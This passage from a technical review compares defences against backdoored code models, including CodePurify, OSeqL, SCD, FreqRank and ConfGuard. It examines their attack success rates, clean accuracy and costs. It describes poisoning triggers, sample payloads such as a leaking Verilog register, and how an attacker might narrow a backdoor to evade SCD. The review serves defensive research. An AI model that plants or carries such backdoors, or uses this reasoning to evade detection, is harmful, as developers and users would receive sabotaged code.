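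The user may still notice the delay more in generation, where an ordinary code assistant can show its answer as the model writes it. CodePurify needs the complete answer before it can score any copy, so the user would either see nothing until screening finished or see an answer that might later be withdrawn.

### Large models and long files

None of the timings above come from a large model reading a long file, so the following figures are extrapolated. At ten tokens per line, OSeqL would process about 31,000 tokens for a 55-line function (56 copies of about 550 tokens each) and about 10 million for a 1,000-line file (1,001 copies of 10,000 tokens each). The file is 18 times as long, but the work grows about 330 times because both the number of copies and the length of each copy increase. At one dollar per million input tokens, screening the file would cost about ten dollars. CodePurify would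 cost about as much if the file had a similar number of identifiers and statements, plus the cost of the output tokens for every copy.

A model that reads only from left to right computes the same internal values for two copies of the file up to their first difference, so many servers can store these values and reuse them. This would save about half the computation if the masked elements are spread evenly through the file. It does not help with CodeBERT, where each token's representation also depends on later tokens.

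Searching in two stages would reduce the number of calls much further. In a file with 40 functions of 25 lines each, the screen could mask one whole function at a time and then test only the lines of the function that stands out, which takes 66 calls instead of 1,001. However, masking a whole function removes a lot of real code, so clean files might produce more large changes and more false alarms. Neither Mu and colleagues nor Hussain and colleagues tried this, and a defender would have to calibrate each stage separately.

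### Using a signal the server already computes

Some servers for large language models already produce a signal that a screen can use without extra calls. They speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them in one pass. The server accepts a proposed token *x* with probability min(1, *p(x)/q(x)*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the target and the draft give it. At any point in the text, the overall chance of acceptance is

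*1 − ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|*

so it measures how closely the two models agree.

When a trigger activates a backdoor in the target model, the target shifts towards the attacker's answer but a clean draft model does not, so the server usually rejects more of the draft's tokens. SpecGuard, the monitor by Wen and colleagues, records the share of checked tokens that the server accepts for each request. It subtracts the average share for clean requests, divides by the spread of those shares, and raises an alarm if the result is too far from zero. For a service that already uses speculative decoding, the only added work is counting.

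To use SpecGuard, the operator needs the record of accepted and rejected tokens, which an outside user normally cannot access. SpecGuard also does not locate the trigger, so it can quarantine a request but cannot repair it. A classifier that returns a single label produces no stream of tokens to check, so SpecGuard could not replace CodePurify or OSeqL for defect or clone detection.

Wen and colleagues tested SpecGuard on target models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, far larger than the models in the OSeqL experiments. Their four prompt sets covered general conversations, exam questions, school mathematics and truthfulness, and none is a coding benchmark.

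## Measuring attack success and clean accuracy under the defence

Mu and colleagues ran CodePurify, OSeqL and ONION on the same backdoored models, so the three defences can be compared directly. Their two main measures, attack success rate (ASR) under defence and clean accuracy, are easy to misread on defect detection, where even the undefended models do only a little better than always guessing the same label.

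### The 48 settings

Mu and colleagues planted four kinds of trigger. Two are the fixed and grammatical dead-code triggers of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi. The other two, a different piece of dead code and a renamed identifier, come from CodePoisoner, a published set of poisoning strategies. They left out two other CodePoisoner strategies, one that rewrites constants and so works only on code that contains them, and one in which a language model proposes trigger statements and a person has to choose among them.

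They used each trigger to poison 1% or 5% of the training data, then fine-tuned CodeBERT or CodeT5 on defect detection, clone detection or program repair. The four triggers, two poisoning rates, two models and three tasks make 48 settings. They do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

The attack tests used triggered versions of all 1,255 defective functions in the Devign test set, all 1,329 true clones among 10,000 test pairs, and a random 15% of the repair test set (875 functions).

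They also tested two defences that clean the training data: spectral signatures and activation clustering, which groups samples by the model's internal activations. OSeqL has no results on program repair because it works only on classifiers.

### Attack success with the defence switched on

Each figure below is the average attack success rate, in percent, over eight settings.

| Task and model | No defence | CodePurify | OSeqL | ONION |
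|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.92 | 44.24 | 63.84 | 74.45 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.10 | 4.32 | 74.82 | 64.21 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100 | 17.98 | 57.28 | 96.66 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100 | 16.86 | 57.34 | 95.55 |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.53 | 2.39 | – | 47.62 |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 98.97 | 2.56 | – | 59.70 |

CodePurify has the lowest average in every row. OSeqL did better in four of the 32 individual settings where both ran:

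| Setting | OSeqL | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT, CodePoisoner dead code, 1% | 52.51 | 52.91 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT, grammatical trigger, 5% | 9.71 | 11.59 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5, grammatical trigger, 5% | 17.46 | 19.86 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5, CodePoisoner dead code, 1% | 14.00 | 18.36 |

These leads are small. The lead on defect detection is five functions out of 1,255, and the largest is 58 clone pairs out of 1,329.

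Renamed identifiers account for much of OSeqL's high average attack success rate. On clone detection with CodeBERT, the attack still worked under OSeqL on 98% of inputs with a renamed identifier and 44% of those with dead code. This gap is expected because OSeqL deletes one line at a time. Under CodePurify, the attack worked on 21% and 17% of these inputs, respectively. ONION did no better than OSeqL on renamed identifiers, with attack success rates between 92% and 100% on clone detection.

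The defences that clean the training data gave mixed results. Spectral signatures left the attack success rate at 100% in every clone detection setting. With activation clustering, the rate averaged 14.60% on program repair with CodeBERT, mostly because the attack still succeeded 98% of the time with grammatical triggers at a 1% poisoning rate. The other seven settings average 2.7%, close to CodePurify's 2.39%. CodePurify's advantage on this task is that its attack success rate never exceeded 5.94% with either model.

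Mu and colleagues claim in their abstract that CodePurify improves average defence performance by at least 40%, 40% and 12% on the three tasks. These figures are CodePurify's lead over the best other defence in percentage points, averaged over the two models. For defect detection, the lead was 19.6 points on CodeBERT and 59.9 on CodeT5, so the claimed improvement for that task depends mostly on the 4.32% in the table.

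### Accuracy and BLEU on clean inputs

The next table gives accuracy for the two classification tasks and BLEU for program repair, again averaged over eight settings.

| Task and model | No defence | CodePurify | OSeqL | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 62.52 | 62.29 | 57.99 | 58.03 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 60.54 | 59.56 | 52.27 | 56.41 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 96.93 | 96.62 | 94.80 | 95.87 |
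| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 97.31 | 95.82 | 94.49 | 96.07 |
| Program repair, CodeBERT (BLEU) | 83.29 | 83.14 | – | 47.76 |
| Program repair, CodeT5 (BLEU) | 83.59 | 83.45 | – | 57.43 |

ONION's result on program repair is the worst in the table. CodeBERT's BLEU fell from 83.29 to 47.76, and the attack still succeeded on almost half of the triggered inputs. Code contains many rare names, and a classifier can often still work when ONION deletes them. But a repair model has to write out the whole corrected function, and it cannot copy names that ONION has removed.

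The defect detection test set has 2,732 functions, of which 1,255 are defective and 1,477 are safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would be right 54.1% of the time. The undefended CodeBERT models score 62.5%, only about eight points better. OSeqL and ONION lower CodeBERT's accuracy by four or five points, which removes more than half of that advantage. With OSeqL, CodeT5 scores 52.27%, which is worse than always answering "safe".

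The same check matters for clone detection, where always answering "not a clone" gives 86.7% accuracy. Undefended models reach about 97%, so a drop of about ten points would leave them no better than this constant answer. F1 is more informative here because the constant answer finds no clones and scores zero. Lee and colleagues measured an F1 of 90.7% for a clean model on this task.

A baseline that copies the buggy function unchanged would probably get a high BLEU score, since a fix leaves most of a function as it was. Mu and colleagues do not report that score. The small BLEU losses under CodePurify (0.15 and 0.14 points) therefore show that the models' output is about as close to the developers' fixes as before, but not how much of the models' ability to fix bugs remains.

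CodePurify lowers accuracy on defect detection with CodeBERT by an average of 0.23 points, equivalent to misclassifying about six more functions. Lee and colleagues trained clean models on the same task and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 points between runs, so retraining the model would often change its accuracy by more than using CodePurify does. In four of the eight CodeBERT settings, accuracy with and without CodePurify was identical to two decimal places.

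The average for CodeT5 is less representative. At a 5% poisoning rate, CodePurify lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.07 points, or two functions. At 1%, it lowered accuracy by 3.48 points with CodePoisoner's dead code and by 3.14 points with a renamed identifier. The second drop, from 59.44% to 56.30%, removed more than half of the model's lead over the constant guess. Mu and colleagues do not discuss the difference between poisoning rates. The threshold might suit some models better than others, or CodeT5 might depend more on single names when the backdoor is weaker.

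### Why OSeqL looks different in its own tests

The clone detection results for OSeqL are inconsistent with those of Hussain and colleagues. OSeqL reports only lines whose deletion flips the answer, so deleting the reported line after a false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

In Hussain and colleagues' tests, OSeqL with the interquartile range rule flagged 87% of clean clone pairs for CodeBERT. Reversing that share of answers from a model that is 97% accurate would reduce its accuracy to about 15%, but Mu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.80%. A possible difference in the mix of clean pairs between the two tests can't explain the gap. Even if OSeqL raised false alarms only on true clones, which make up 13% of the test pairs in the CodePurify experiments, accuracy would fall by about 12 points instead of two.

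Mu and colleagues' version must therefore have raised far fewer alarms or used the reported line in another way. They do not say which outlier rule they chose or how they turned a reported line into a new answer. Fewer alarms would also help explain why their OSeqL stopped only about half of the dead-code attacks on clone detection, when the original located the trigger in all 500 triggered pairs for CodeBERT. Another likely reason is that some of their triggers span several lines, while Hussain and colleagues used only single-line triggers.

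The comparison's finding that OSeqL is weak against renamed identifiers still holds, because that weakness follows from the method itself. But the comparison is poor evidence about which screen does better on single-line dead code.

### Ordinary mistakes inside the attack success rate

Even a clean defect detector labels many defective functions safe. So even if a screen removed every trigger and restored the original code perfectly, the attack success rate under defence would equal the model's ordinary miss rate.

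Models with the same accuracy can have very different miss rates. A model with 62.52% accuracy on the Devign test set makes 1,024 mistakes. If all of them are on safe functions, its miss rate is zero, and if all of them are on defective functions, its miss rate is 82%.

Hussain and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on triggered inputs that changed a correct answer. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' formula counts an input as a success only if the model gave a different answer before the trigger was added. Mu and colleagues used all 1,255 defective functions, so their undefended rate of nearly 100% includes every function that the model would have called safe without the trigger.

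Another correction comes from *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, in which Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on text models that use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger. One attack rewrote film reviews in the style of poetry and reached a success rate of 93.35% on a backdoored BERT model, but a clean BERT model also gave the attacker's label on 79.45% of the same reviews. The researchers found that this happened because some rewritten reviews were so unlike the training data that a model could be expected to get them wrong, and in others the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the attacker's label was correct.

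Shen and colleagues propose to subtract the clean model's rate. With *f_p* for the poisoned model, *f_c* for the clean one and *T_p* for the triggered test set, the attack success rate difference is

*ASRD = | ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p) |*

The difference is 13.9 points for the poetry attack and 91 points for an attack on BERT that inserts a rare word. A researcher can easily compute this difference, but a defender who has only the backdoored model cannot.

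Anyone using the formula to judge a defence needs to drop the absolute value. With fixed triggers at a 5% poisoning rate, CodePurify on CodeBERT left an attack success rate of 36.33%. The clean CodeBERT model of Lee and colleagues gave the attacker's answer on 56.7% of inputs with a fixed dead-code trigger. The signed difference is about −20 points, so the model labels repaired functions defective more often than a clean model would. With the absolute value, the same result would look like 20 points of surviving attack.

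The correction matters less on the other tasks, where clean models rarely give the attacker's answer. The 2.39% on program repair with CodeBERT (21 of 875 functions) therefore represents real attacks that got through. On clone detection, the clean model gives the attacker's answer about 8% of the time, so surviving triggers and bad repairs account for up to ten points of CodePurify's 17.98%.

### Testing the 4.32% figure

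A perfect repair would give each triggered function the same answer as its clean original. If CodePurify achieved this on CodeT5, the model's ordinary miss rate would be 4.32%, and the rest of its behaviour follows from the accuracy:

1. An accuracy of 60.54% on 2,732 functions means 1,654 correct answers.
2. A miss rate of 4.32% means that the model correctly labels 1,201 of the 1,255 defective functions.
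3. That leaves 453 correct answers for the 1,477 safe functions, or 31%.

The model would have to classify the other 69% of safe functions as defective. The same calculation gives between 65% and 72% for each of the eight CodeT5 settings. For CodeBERT, whose average rate is 44.24%, it gives 32%.

We can estimate typical error rates for such models from Hussain and colleagues' paper. For each of five models, it reports an attack success rate and the number of triggered functions that changed a correct answer. Dividing this count by the success rate gives a whole number for all five, such as 510 for CodeBERT (442 / 0.8667) and 580 for CodeT5 (436 / 0.7517). This is almost certainly the number of defective functions that the model labels correctly without a trigger. Combined with each model's accuracy, and assuming the test set has the same 1,255 defective functions, it gives the error rates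 in the first five rows below. The last two rows assume that CodePurify's repairs were perfect.

| Model | Defective functions called safe | Safe functions called defective |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, OSeqL tests | 59% | 19% |
| CodeT5, OSeqL tests | 54% | 23% |
| PLBART, OSeqL tests | 50% | 26% |
| BART, OSeqL tests | 49% | 26% |
| RoBERTa, OSeqL tests | 39% | 36% |
| CodeBERT, CodePurify tests | 44% | 32% |
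| CodeT5, CodePurify tests | 4% | 69% |

The CodeBERT result from the CodePurify tests falls within the range of the other models. The 44% rate is about what a model of this quality gets wrong with no attacker involved, so CodePurify may have removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect there, even though 44% is much higher than 4%. OSeqL's average of 53% on CodeBERT's dead-code settings is also close to an ordinary miss rate.

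The CodeT5 result is far outside the range, possibly because these eight models really do classify about four in five functions as defective. Training choices can shift a classifier's balance between false positives and false negatives, but it would be surprising for all eight models to be so skewed when the CodeT5 model in the OSeqL tests was not.

A more likely explanation is that the repair makes CodeT5 more likely to predict "defective". Some of CodeBERT's replacements may not compile, and CodeT5 may treat such code as a sign of a defect. This would barely affect clean accuracy, because the screen leaves most clean functions unaltered. The attack would still fail, which matters most to a security team. But the low attack success rate would then mean that CodePurify makes the model call triggered code defective whether or not it is, which is closer to rejecting the input than to recovering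 the right answer. A mistake in the evaluation code is also possible.

To settle this, one could run the same CodeT5 models without CodePurify on the 1,255 defective functions, before adding triggers, and count the "safe" answers. If the models call about 4% of the functions safe, the published figure reflects a good repair of a model biased towards answering "defective". If they call about half of them safe, something in the repair is changing the answers.

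A further test would show whether CodePurify restores the model's ordinary behaviour or pushes it towards predicting "defective". The researcher would insert the trigger into the 1,477 safe functions, run CodePurify on them and count how many the model classifies as defective. A good repair would return this share to the model's ordinary rate on clean safe functions, while a push towards "defective" would raise it well above that rate. Mu and colleagues inserted triggers only into defective functions, so their results can't distinguish the two. Both tests use data and models that they already had and would take only minutes per model at the speeds they report.

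### Removing one part of CodePurify at a time

Mu and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of CodePurify on the models with a 5% poisoning rate. They report that the results at 1% follow a similar trend.

| Version | What it leaves out | Effect on attacks | Effect on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePurify-E | The entropy test, so it repairs every input | Slightly lower attack success | Much worse; BLEU on program repair 25% lower for CodeBERT and 32% lower for CodeT5 |
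| CodePurify-S | Masking of statements, so it repairs only identifiers | Much weaker against dead code | Better than CodePurify-V |
| CodePurify-V | Masking of identifiers, so it repairs only statements | Almost no protection against renamed identifiers | Worse than CodePurify-S |

CodePurify-E, which repairs every input, lowers the attack success rate only slightly compared with the full method. If the entropy test wrongly treated many triggered inputs as clean, repairing every input would lower the rate much more. The test therefore seems to miss few triggered inputs at the thresholds that Mu and colleagues used. Most of the 44% attack success rate that remains on defect detection with CodeBERT must come from ordinary mistakes or from repairs that left the trigger in place.

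Even when CodePurify repairs every input, it lowers BLEU on CodeBERT less than ONION, which lowered it by 43%. On CodeT5 the two losses are almost equal, at 32% and 31%.

The two partial versions confirm that CodePurify needs both kinds of masking. Mu and colleagues suggest that a defender who knows which attack to expect could still choose one partial version to preserve more accuracy on clean inputs. They recommend CodePurify-S for statement-level attacks and CodePurify-V for identifier-level attacks, but their definitions imply the reverse, that CodePurify-S should be used against renamed identifiers and CodePurify-V against dead code. Few defenders know in advance which trigger an attacker has planted, and Mu and colleagues recommend the full method for those who don't.

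## Screening requests to code generators

Program repair is the only task in the OSeqL and CodePurify experiments in which the model writes code, and in that task the attacker's infinite loop replaced the whole answer. A code generator writes new code from a request, which may be an English sentence, a comment above an empty function or a half-finished file. An attacker who targets a generator usually wants it to write useful code that contains a harmful passage, called the payload.

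### What changes when the model writes code

OSeqL raises an alarm only if deleting a line changes the predicted class, but code generators do not predict classes. Their output tends to change whenever the request changes, with or without a trigger. For example, two slightly different wordings of a request for the same sorting function may produce different algorithms and variable names, and both answers can be correct. Deleting a line can also change the task. If the sentence "the reset is active low" is deleted from a request for a circuit, a clean model should write a different circuit.

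CodePurify does not have this problem, but it averages the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so a short payload has little effect on the result. If ten of an answer's 300 tokens are the payload, the average falls by only about 0.03 even when masking the trigger lowers the probability of all ten from 1 to 0.

The trigger may also lie outside the code, in an English sentence or in a comment in a half-finished file. CodePurify masks only the identifiers and statements that a parser finds, so the published method would leave a trigger in either place untouched.

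*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that the attacker types from triggers that ordinary users type. If the trigger is a common word such as "security", an honest engineer who asks for a secure module activates the backdoor, and rejecting the request would deny that engineer the code.

A screen for a code generator can look for signs of an attack in the output as well as in the input, because an attacked generator writes a particular passage that a clean model would almost never write. The output of a classifier is less useful for screening because an attacked defect detector answers "safe", which is also the right answer for many clean functions.

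### How Semantic Consensus Decoding works

*Semantic Consensus Decoding*, from February 2026, proposes a method of the same name (SCD) for models that write Verilog. A Verilog request consists of a specification in English and a module header that lists the circuit's name, inputs and outputs. The generated code counts as correct if it passes a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs.

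The payload in these experiments is two lines of code that add a register to copy the module's inputs, with an attribute that stops the design tools from removing it. The circuit's outputs stay the same, so the code passes the testbench, but the copied data may leak through side channels. Nobody can remove the register once the chip is made.

SCD assumes that attackers will nearly always put triggers in a request's non-functional requirements, such as "clean code" or "efficient", which do not affect the testbench. Functional requirements, such as "8-bit" or "synchronous", determine what the circuit does. The SCD paper gives three reasons for this assumption. A trigger that changes the circuit's behaviour may make it fail the testbench. A functional trigger has to be rare enough not to fire by accident, yet common enough in the training data for the model to learn it. And the attacker can't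 control which circuits customers ask for.

The method then works as follows:

1. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the extractor, rewrites the specification to contain only functional requirements. For example, "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".
2. The code model reads both versions, each with the module header, and produces two sets of logits for the next token. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.
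3. SCD measures the distance between the two sets.
4. It combines them, giving the full specification less weight as the distance grows, and the model picks the next token from the result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the code is complete.

Write *ℓ_full* for the logits from the full specification, *ℓ_key* for those from the extracted one, and *V* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The distance is

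*D = √( (1/V) Σᵢ (ℓ_full,i − ℓ_key,i)² )*

and the combined logits are

*ℓ = ℓ_key + exp(−βD) · (ℓ_full − ℓ_key)*

The constant *β* sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows, and its default is 1.5. The full specification gets a weight of 0.86 at a distance of 0.1, 0.22 at 1, and 0.01 at 3. If the two versions lead to similar predictions, the model answers almost as it would from the unchanged specification. If the predictions differ widely, it follows the extracted version.

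The team kept the non-functional text because harmless remarks can contain useful guidance, although discarding it altogether would be simpler. With the weighting, SCD never has to decide whether a request contains a trigger. It therefore needs no alarm threshold, but it still needs a value for *β*.

### The limit on how strong an attack can be

The SCD paper also derives an upper limit on how much of the trigger's effect survives. If the trigger shifts the logits by *Δ*, and *D* is about equal to *Δ*, the surviving shift is *Δ* · exp(−*βΔ*). Its maximum is 1/(*βe*), or about 0.25 with the default setting, reached when *Δ* = 1/*β*. By this argument, training a stronger backdoor only makes SCD suppress it more.

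The weak point is the assumption that *D* is about equal to *Δ*, because *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raises the logit of one token by 10 and leaves the other 31,999 unchanged, the distance is 10/√32,000, or 0.056. The weight is then 0.92, and 9.2 of the 10 points remain. The limit applies to the average shift, but the attacker cares about only a few tokens. The backdoors in the experiments evidently shifted many logits at once, since SCD stopped them. An attacker who knew about SCD could try to train a backdoor with a narrower effect.

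### Attack success before and after

The team fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder) on Verilog data with a poisoning rate of 5%. They tested on VerilogEval-v2 (156 tasks) and ResBench (56 tasks), with a trigger in every task. The table shows the ASR on VerilogEval-v2 in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION, removing five tokens | Paraphrase by GPT-5 | SCD |
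|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "cf", inserted three times | 90.2 | 36.3 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| The sentence "Make sure the code is correct." | 89.1 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| The word "security" before "Verilog module" | 88.2 | 79.5 | 49.4 | 0.8 |

ONION and paraphrasing fall short because a trigger such as "security" can still work after either defence is applied. The word reads naturally, so ONION is unlikely to remove it. Paraphrasing may change it to "secure" or "safe", but those words also trigger some of the backdoored models. SCD does well because its extractor removes remarks about quality whether or not they look suspicious.

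On ResBench, the average ASR fell from 92.9% to a reported 1.4%. The CodeLlama results in that average match those listed for *β* = 2.5, not the default of 1.5. With the default, the average is still low, at about 2.6%.

Tests with other values of *β* also help explain why some attacks survived. As *β* rises, the model relies more on the extracted specification. Most of the surviving attacks fail at *β* = 2.5, so they had succeeded because the model still gave the full specification some weight. A few still succeed at every higher setting, such as those on two ResBench tasks for CodeLlama with the "cf" trigger, probably because the extractor left the trigger in.

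The right *β* depends on the model. At *β* = 0.5, no attack on DeepSeek-Coder succeeded, while the ASR on VerilogEval-v2 was still 88% for CodeLlama and 80% for Qwen2.5-Coder. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't use the ASR to tune *β*. The safest approach is probably to raise *β* until clean answers start to get worse.

SCD also kept the ASR low across poisoning rates and model sizes. For Qwen2.5-Coder on VerilogEval-v2, the ASR under defence was 1.5% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 4.7% at 10%. As model size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the undefended ASR rose from 79% to 94%, while the ASR under defence was between about 3% and 4% for the smallest and largest models.

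All these figures count only one kind of payload, which a program recognises by its pattern. If a backdoored model wrote a different kind of hardware trojan, that output would not add to the ASR.

### Functional correctness and cost

The team measured correctness with Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first answer passes every test. On VerilogEval-v2, SCD raised Pass@1 for DeepSeek-Coder from 41.9% to 42.5% and lowered it for Qwen2.5-Coder from 45.9% to 44.7%, compared with the same poisoned models without a defence. These changes amount to one or two tasks out of 156.

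The paper's most striking gain, 8.9 points for CodeLlama, is unreliable. The Pass@1 figures under SCD (43.18%, 47.62% and 41.67%) can't all come from 156 tasks, because 43.18% of 156 is not a whole number. They fit 132 tasks for the "cf" trigger and 84 for the other two, while the undefended figures fit 156. The gain therefore seems to come from comparing results on different sets of tasks, and the tasks missing under SCD may have been harder. CodeLlama's ASR under SCD on this benchmark has the same problem.

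The Pass@1 results under SCD all come from triggered prompts. These are a fair stand-in for clean prompts, since the triggers do not alter the task, but the team did not run the defended models on the original prompts. Testbenches also can't show what SCD does to a genuine non-functional request. If an engineer asks for a circuit that resists side-channel attacks, the extractor may well remove that requirement, and the testbench doesn't check for it.

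Two Verilog engineers graded the extractor on 100 specifications from the benchmarks. It kept all the functional requirements and removed everything else in 80 cases, made small errors in 17, and lost important information in three. Phrases such as "efficient implementation" caused some of the failures, because they can imply a real constraint on the design.

The defence depends heavily on the extractor. In an extreme version, the team replaced the extracted specification with the module header alone. The ASR for Qwen2.5-Coder fell to zero at the default *β*, but Pass@1 fell from 45.9% to 17.1%, because many different circuits have the same inputs and outputs and the header does not specify which one to write.

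Extraction takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per request on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Most of the added time comes from the code model computing two predictions for every token, which would double the generation time in a simple implementation. The team optimised theirs and measured about 1.5 seconds for 512 tokens, but gives no time for the same model without SCD, so the slowdown is unknown. Unlike with OSeqL or CodePurify, the number of model runs does not grow with the number of lines or names in the input.

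### FreqRank: finding the passage that keeps coming back

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes FreqRank, which needs only the text of the model's answers. It is based on the idea that a backdoored model will keep writing the payload as long as the trigger is in the request, even when the rest of the request changes a great deal. FreqRank therefore changes the request and looks for text that reappears in the answers.

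FreqRank takes ten random snippets of code or text from a dataset and inserts each into a separate copy of the request. The model answers all ten altered requests. FreqRank then collects the strings that the answers have in common, keeps the ten longest, and sorts these by the number of answers that contain them. Strings with equal counts stay in order of length.

In an invented example, someone asks for a Python function that divides two numbers, and the request contains a trigger. The payload is `benign = 1/0`, which crashes the program.

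| String | Length in characters | Answers containing it, out of ten | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def divide(a, b):` | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| `benign = 1/0` | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| `return a / b` | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| `raise ValueError("b must not be zero")` | 38 | 3 | 4 |

The payload is second in the list, behind a line that any correct answer would contain. Sorting by length alone would have put the harmless error message first. A developer then has to read the list and recognise the malicious string.

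To find the trigger, FreqRank gathers the requests whose answers contained that string and runs the same ranking on those requests. The trigger should be the text they share. The developer can check this by inserting the text into other requests and seeing whether the payload appears.

Borana and colleagues tested this on code completion, code generation and code summarisation. They fine-tuned CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and CodeGemma (2 billion) on Python code with a poisoning rate of 6%. They also gave Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash hidden instructions to write the payload whenever the input contained the trigger. They did not alter Gemini's training, so it is not strictly a backdoored model, although it behaves similarly. The trigger was always the string `###peramaull`, and the average ASR was 86.6%.

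On 100 triggered requests for each combination of model and task, FreqRank ranked the payload first 69% of the time and in the top five 98% of the time. Sorting by length alone ranked it first 33% of the time. The lowest top-five rate was 91%, for code completion with Gemini. With three altered requests instead of ten, the average top-five rate fell from 98% to 81%. More requests probably help because the trigger doesn't always work. If a model writes the payload 80% of the time, about eight answers in ten should contain it, but in a sample of three, only one may contain it.

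FreqRank also worked on a model that another research group had poisoned with a longer Java payload. It ranked that payload first in 88% of cases and always in the top five.

Borana and colleagues ran the ranking only on triggered requests, so the 98% figure doesn't cover clean ones. Every set of ten related answers contains some repeated strings, so a developer whose request has no trigger still gets a list of imports, function headers and common idioms, and has to read it to learn that nothing is wrong. They also describe an automatic version that treats the top string as malicious, looks for a matching trigger and tests it, then tries the second and third strings if that fails, but they report results only for the ranked list.

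Finding the trigger takes several triggered requests. Borana and colleagues mixed triggered requests with clean ones that had produced the payload by accident. They took between two and ten requests in each draw and gave three points if the trigger ranked first, two if it ranked second and one if it ranked third to fifth. They counted the trigger as isolated if it scored more than 15 of 30 points over ten draws. Four requests were enough when half the mixture was clean. This threshold is fairly low, since a trigger that always ranked second would score 20.

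A developer can easily spot `benign = 1/0`, but might miss a more realistic payload, such as a weak encryption setting or a call to an unfamiliar package. Borana and colleagues point out that FreqRank would struggle with a backdoor that removes a line, such as a bounds check, instead of adding one, because the answers would share no suspicious string.

Speed is another problem. The three models took 12 to 19 seconds to generate a sample. If that is the time for one answer, ten answers in a row take two to three minutes, which suits an investigation much better than an assistant in a code editor.

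### ConfGuard: stopping when the model is too certain

Wang and colleagues use the model's confidence to screen requests. In ordinary writing, a language model regularly reaches points where several next words are reasonable, so the probability of its top choice drops. They found that a backdoored model writes its payload without such drops, a pattern they call a sequence lock.

Their explanation is that the payload is repeated many times during training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training samples and the model trains on the data three times, it sees the payload 3,000 times and each clean sample only three times, so it memorises the payload far more strongly than anything else. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it would see the payload only 300 times, so the effect may be weaker. The main experiments used 10%, well above the rates in most of the attacks on code models.

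As the model generates its output, ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens for which the top probability is above 0.99. When the count reaches ten, it reports a triggered input and stops the model. It needs no clean data, second model or extra calls. In one test, ConfGuard raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, while ONION doubled it.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, an unusual sentence structure, and writing in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. Each cell below gives the share of triggered inputs ConfGuard caught, then the false alarm rate, both averaged over the five attacks.

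| Model | SIQA (everyday reasoning) | UltraChat (conversations) | CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |

ConfGuard's detection rates are high for every style of trigger, including those that ONION misses, because it does not use the input. But the rates cover only triggered inputs for which the model wrote the full payload.

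None of these datasets contains coding tasks. The main payload was a shell command that downloads and runs a program, but the requests were questions and conversations. Code is likely to cause more false alarms than conversation because so much of it is predictable. Once a model has written the first words of a standard licence notice, it may well assign over 99% probability to each of the next hundred tokens. Closing brackets, repeated variable names and routine loops also produce long runs of high-probability tokens. In program repair, where the model copies most of its input, ten such tokens in a row are probably normal.

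Longer answers may also trigger more false alarms. Wang and colleagues capped answers at 50 tokens, but a function can easily have 500. If each block of 50 tokens had an independent 5.3% chance of a false alarm, the rate for Llama on conversations, about 42% of clean 500-token answers would trigger at least one.

A defender could calibrate ConfGuard on clean code, using the longest run of confident tokens in each answer as the score. A limit of 40 tokens, for example, would not flag most ordinary loops, but it would also miss any shorter payload. Wang and colleagues found that the best limit varied across their datasets, from about 9 tokens on CommonsenseQA to 14 on the other two.

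### Choosing between the three

| | SCD | FreqRank | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from the model | Logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, and control over the choice of token | The text of about ten answers | The probability of the top token |
| Needs from the request | A specification whose functional part the extractor can separate | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| When it acts | Before and during generation | After generation | During generation |
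| What the user gets | One finished answer, with no warning | A ranked list of suspicious strings, and possibly the trigger | An alarm and an unfinished answer |
| Tests on code | Verilog | Mostly Python | None |

SCD is designed for a defender who can reach the model only through an interface but can still change how it picks tokens. Few commercial services allow this. Wang and colleagues note that most return probabilities for only the top few tokens, which is enough for ConfGuard but not for SCD. In practice, SCD is for whoever runs the model, whether a user or a company. FreqRank works with any service that returns text.

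SCD is the only one of the three that gives the user a usable answer without human help. However, it doesn't alert anyone to the attack, so an operator should at least log requests with unusually large distances. The extractor is also specific to Verilog. A version for Python would need new training data and a workable way to separate what a function must do from how it should be written, which may be hard when the request is a half-finished file rather than a specification.

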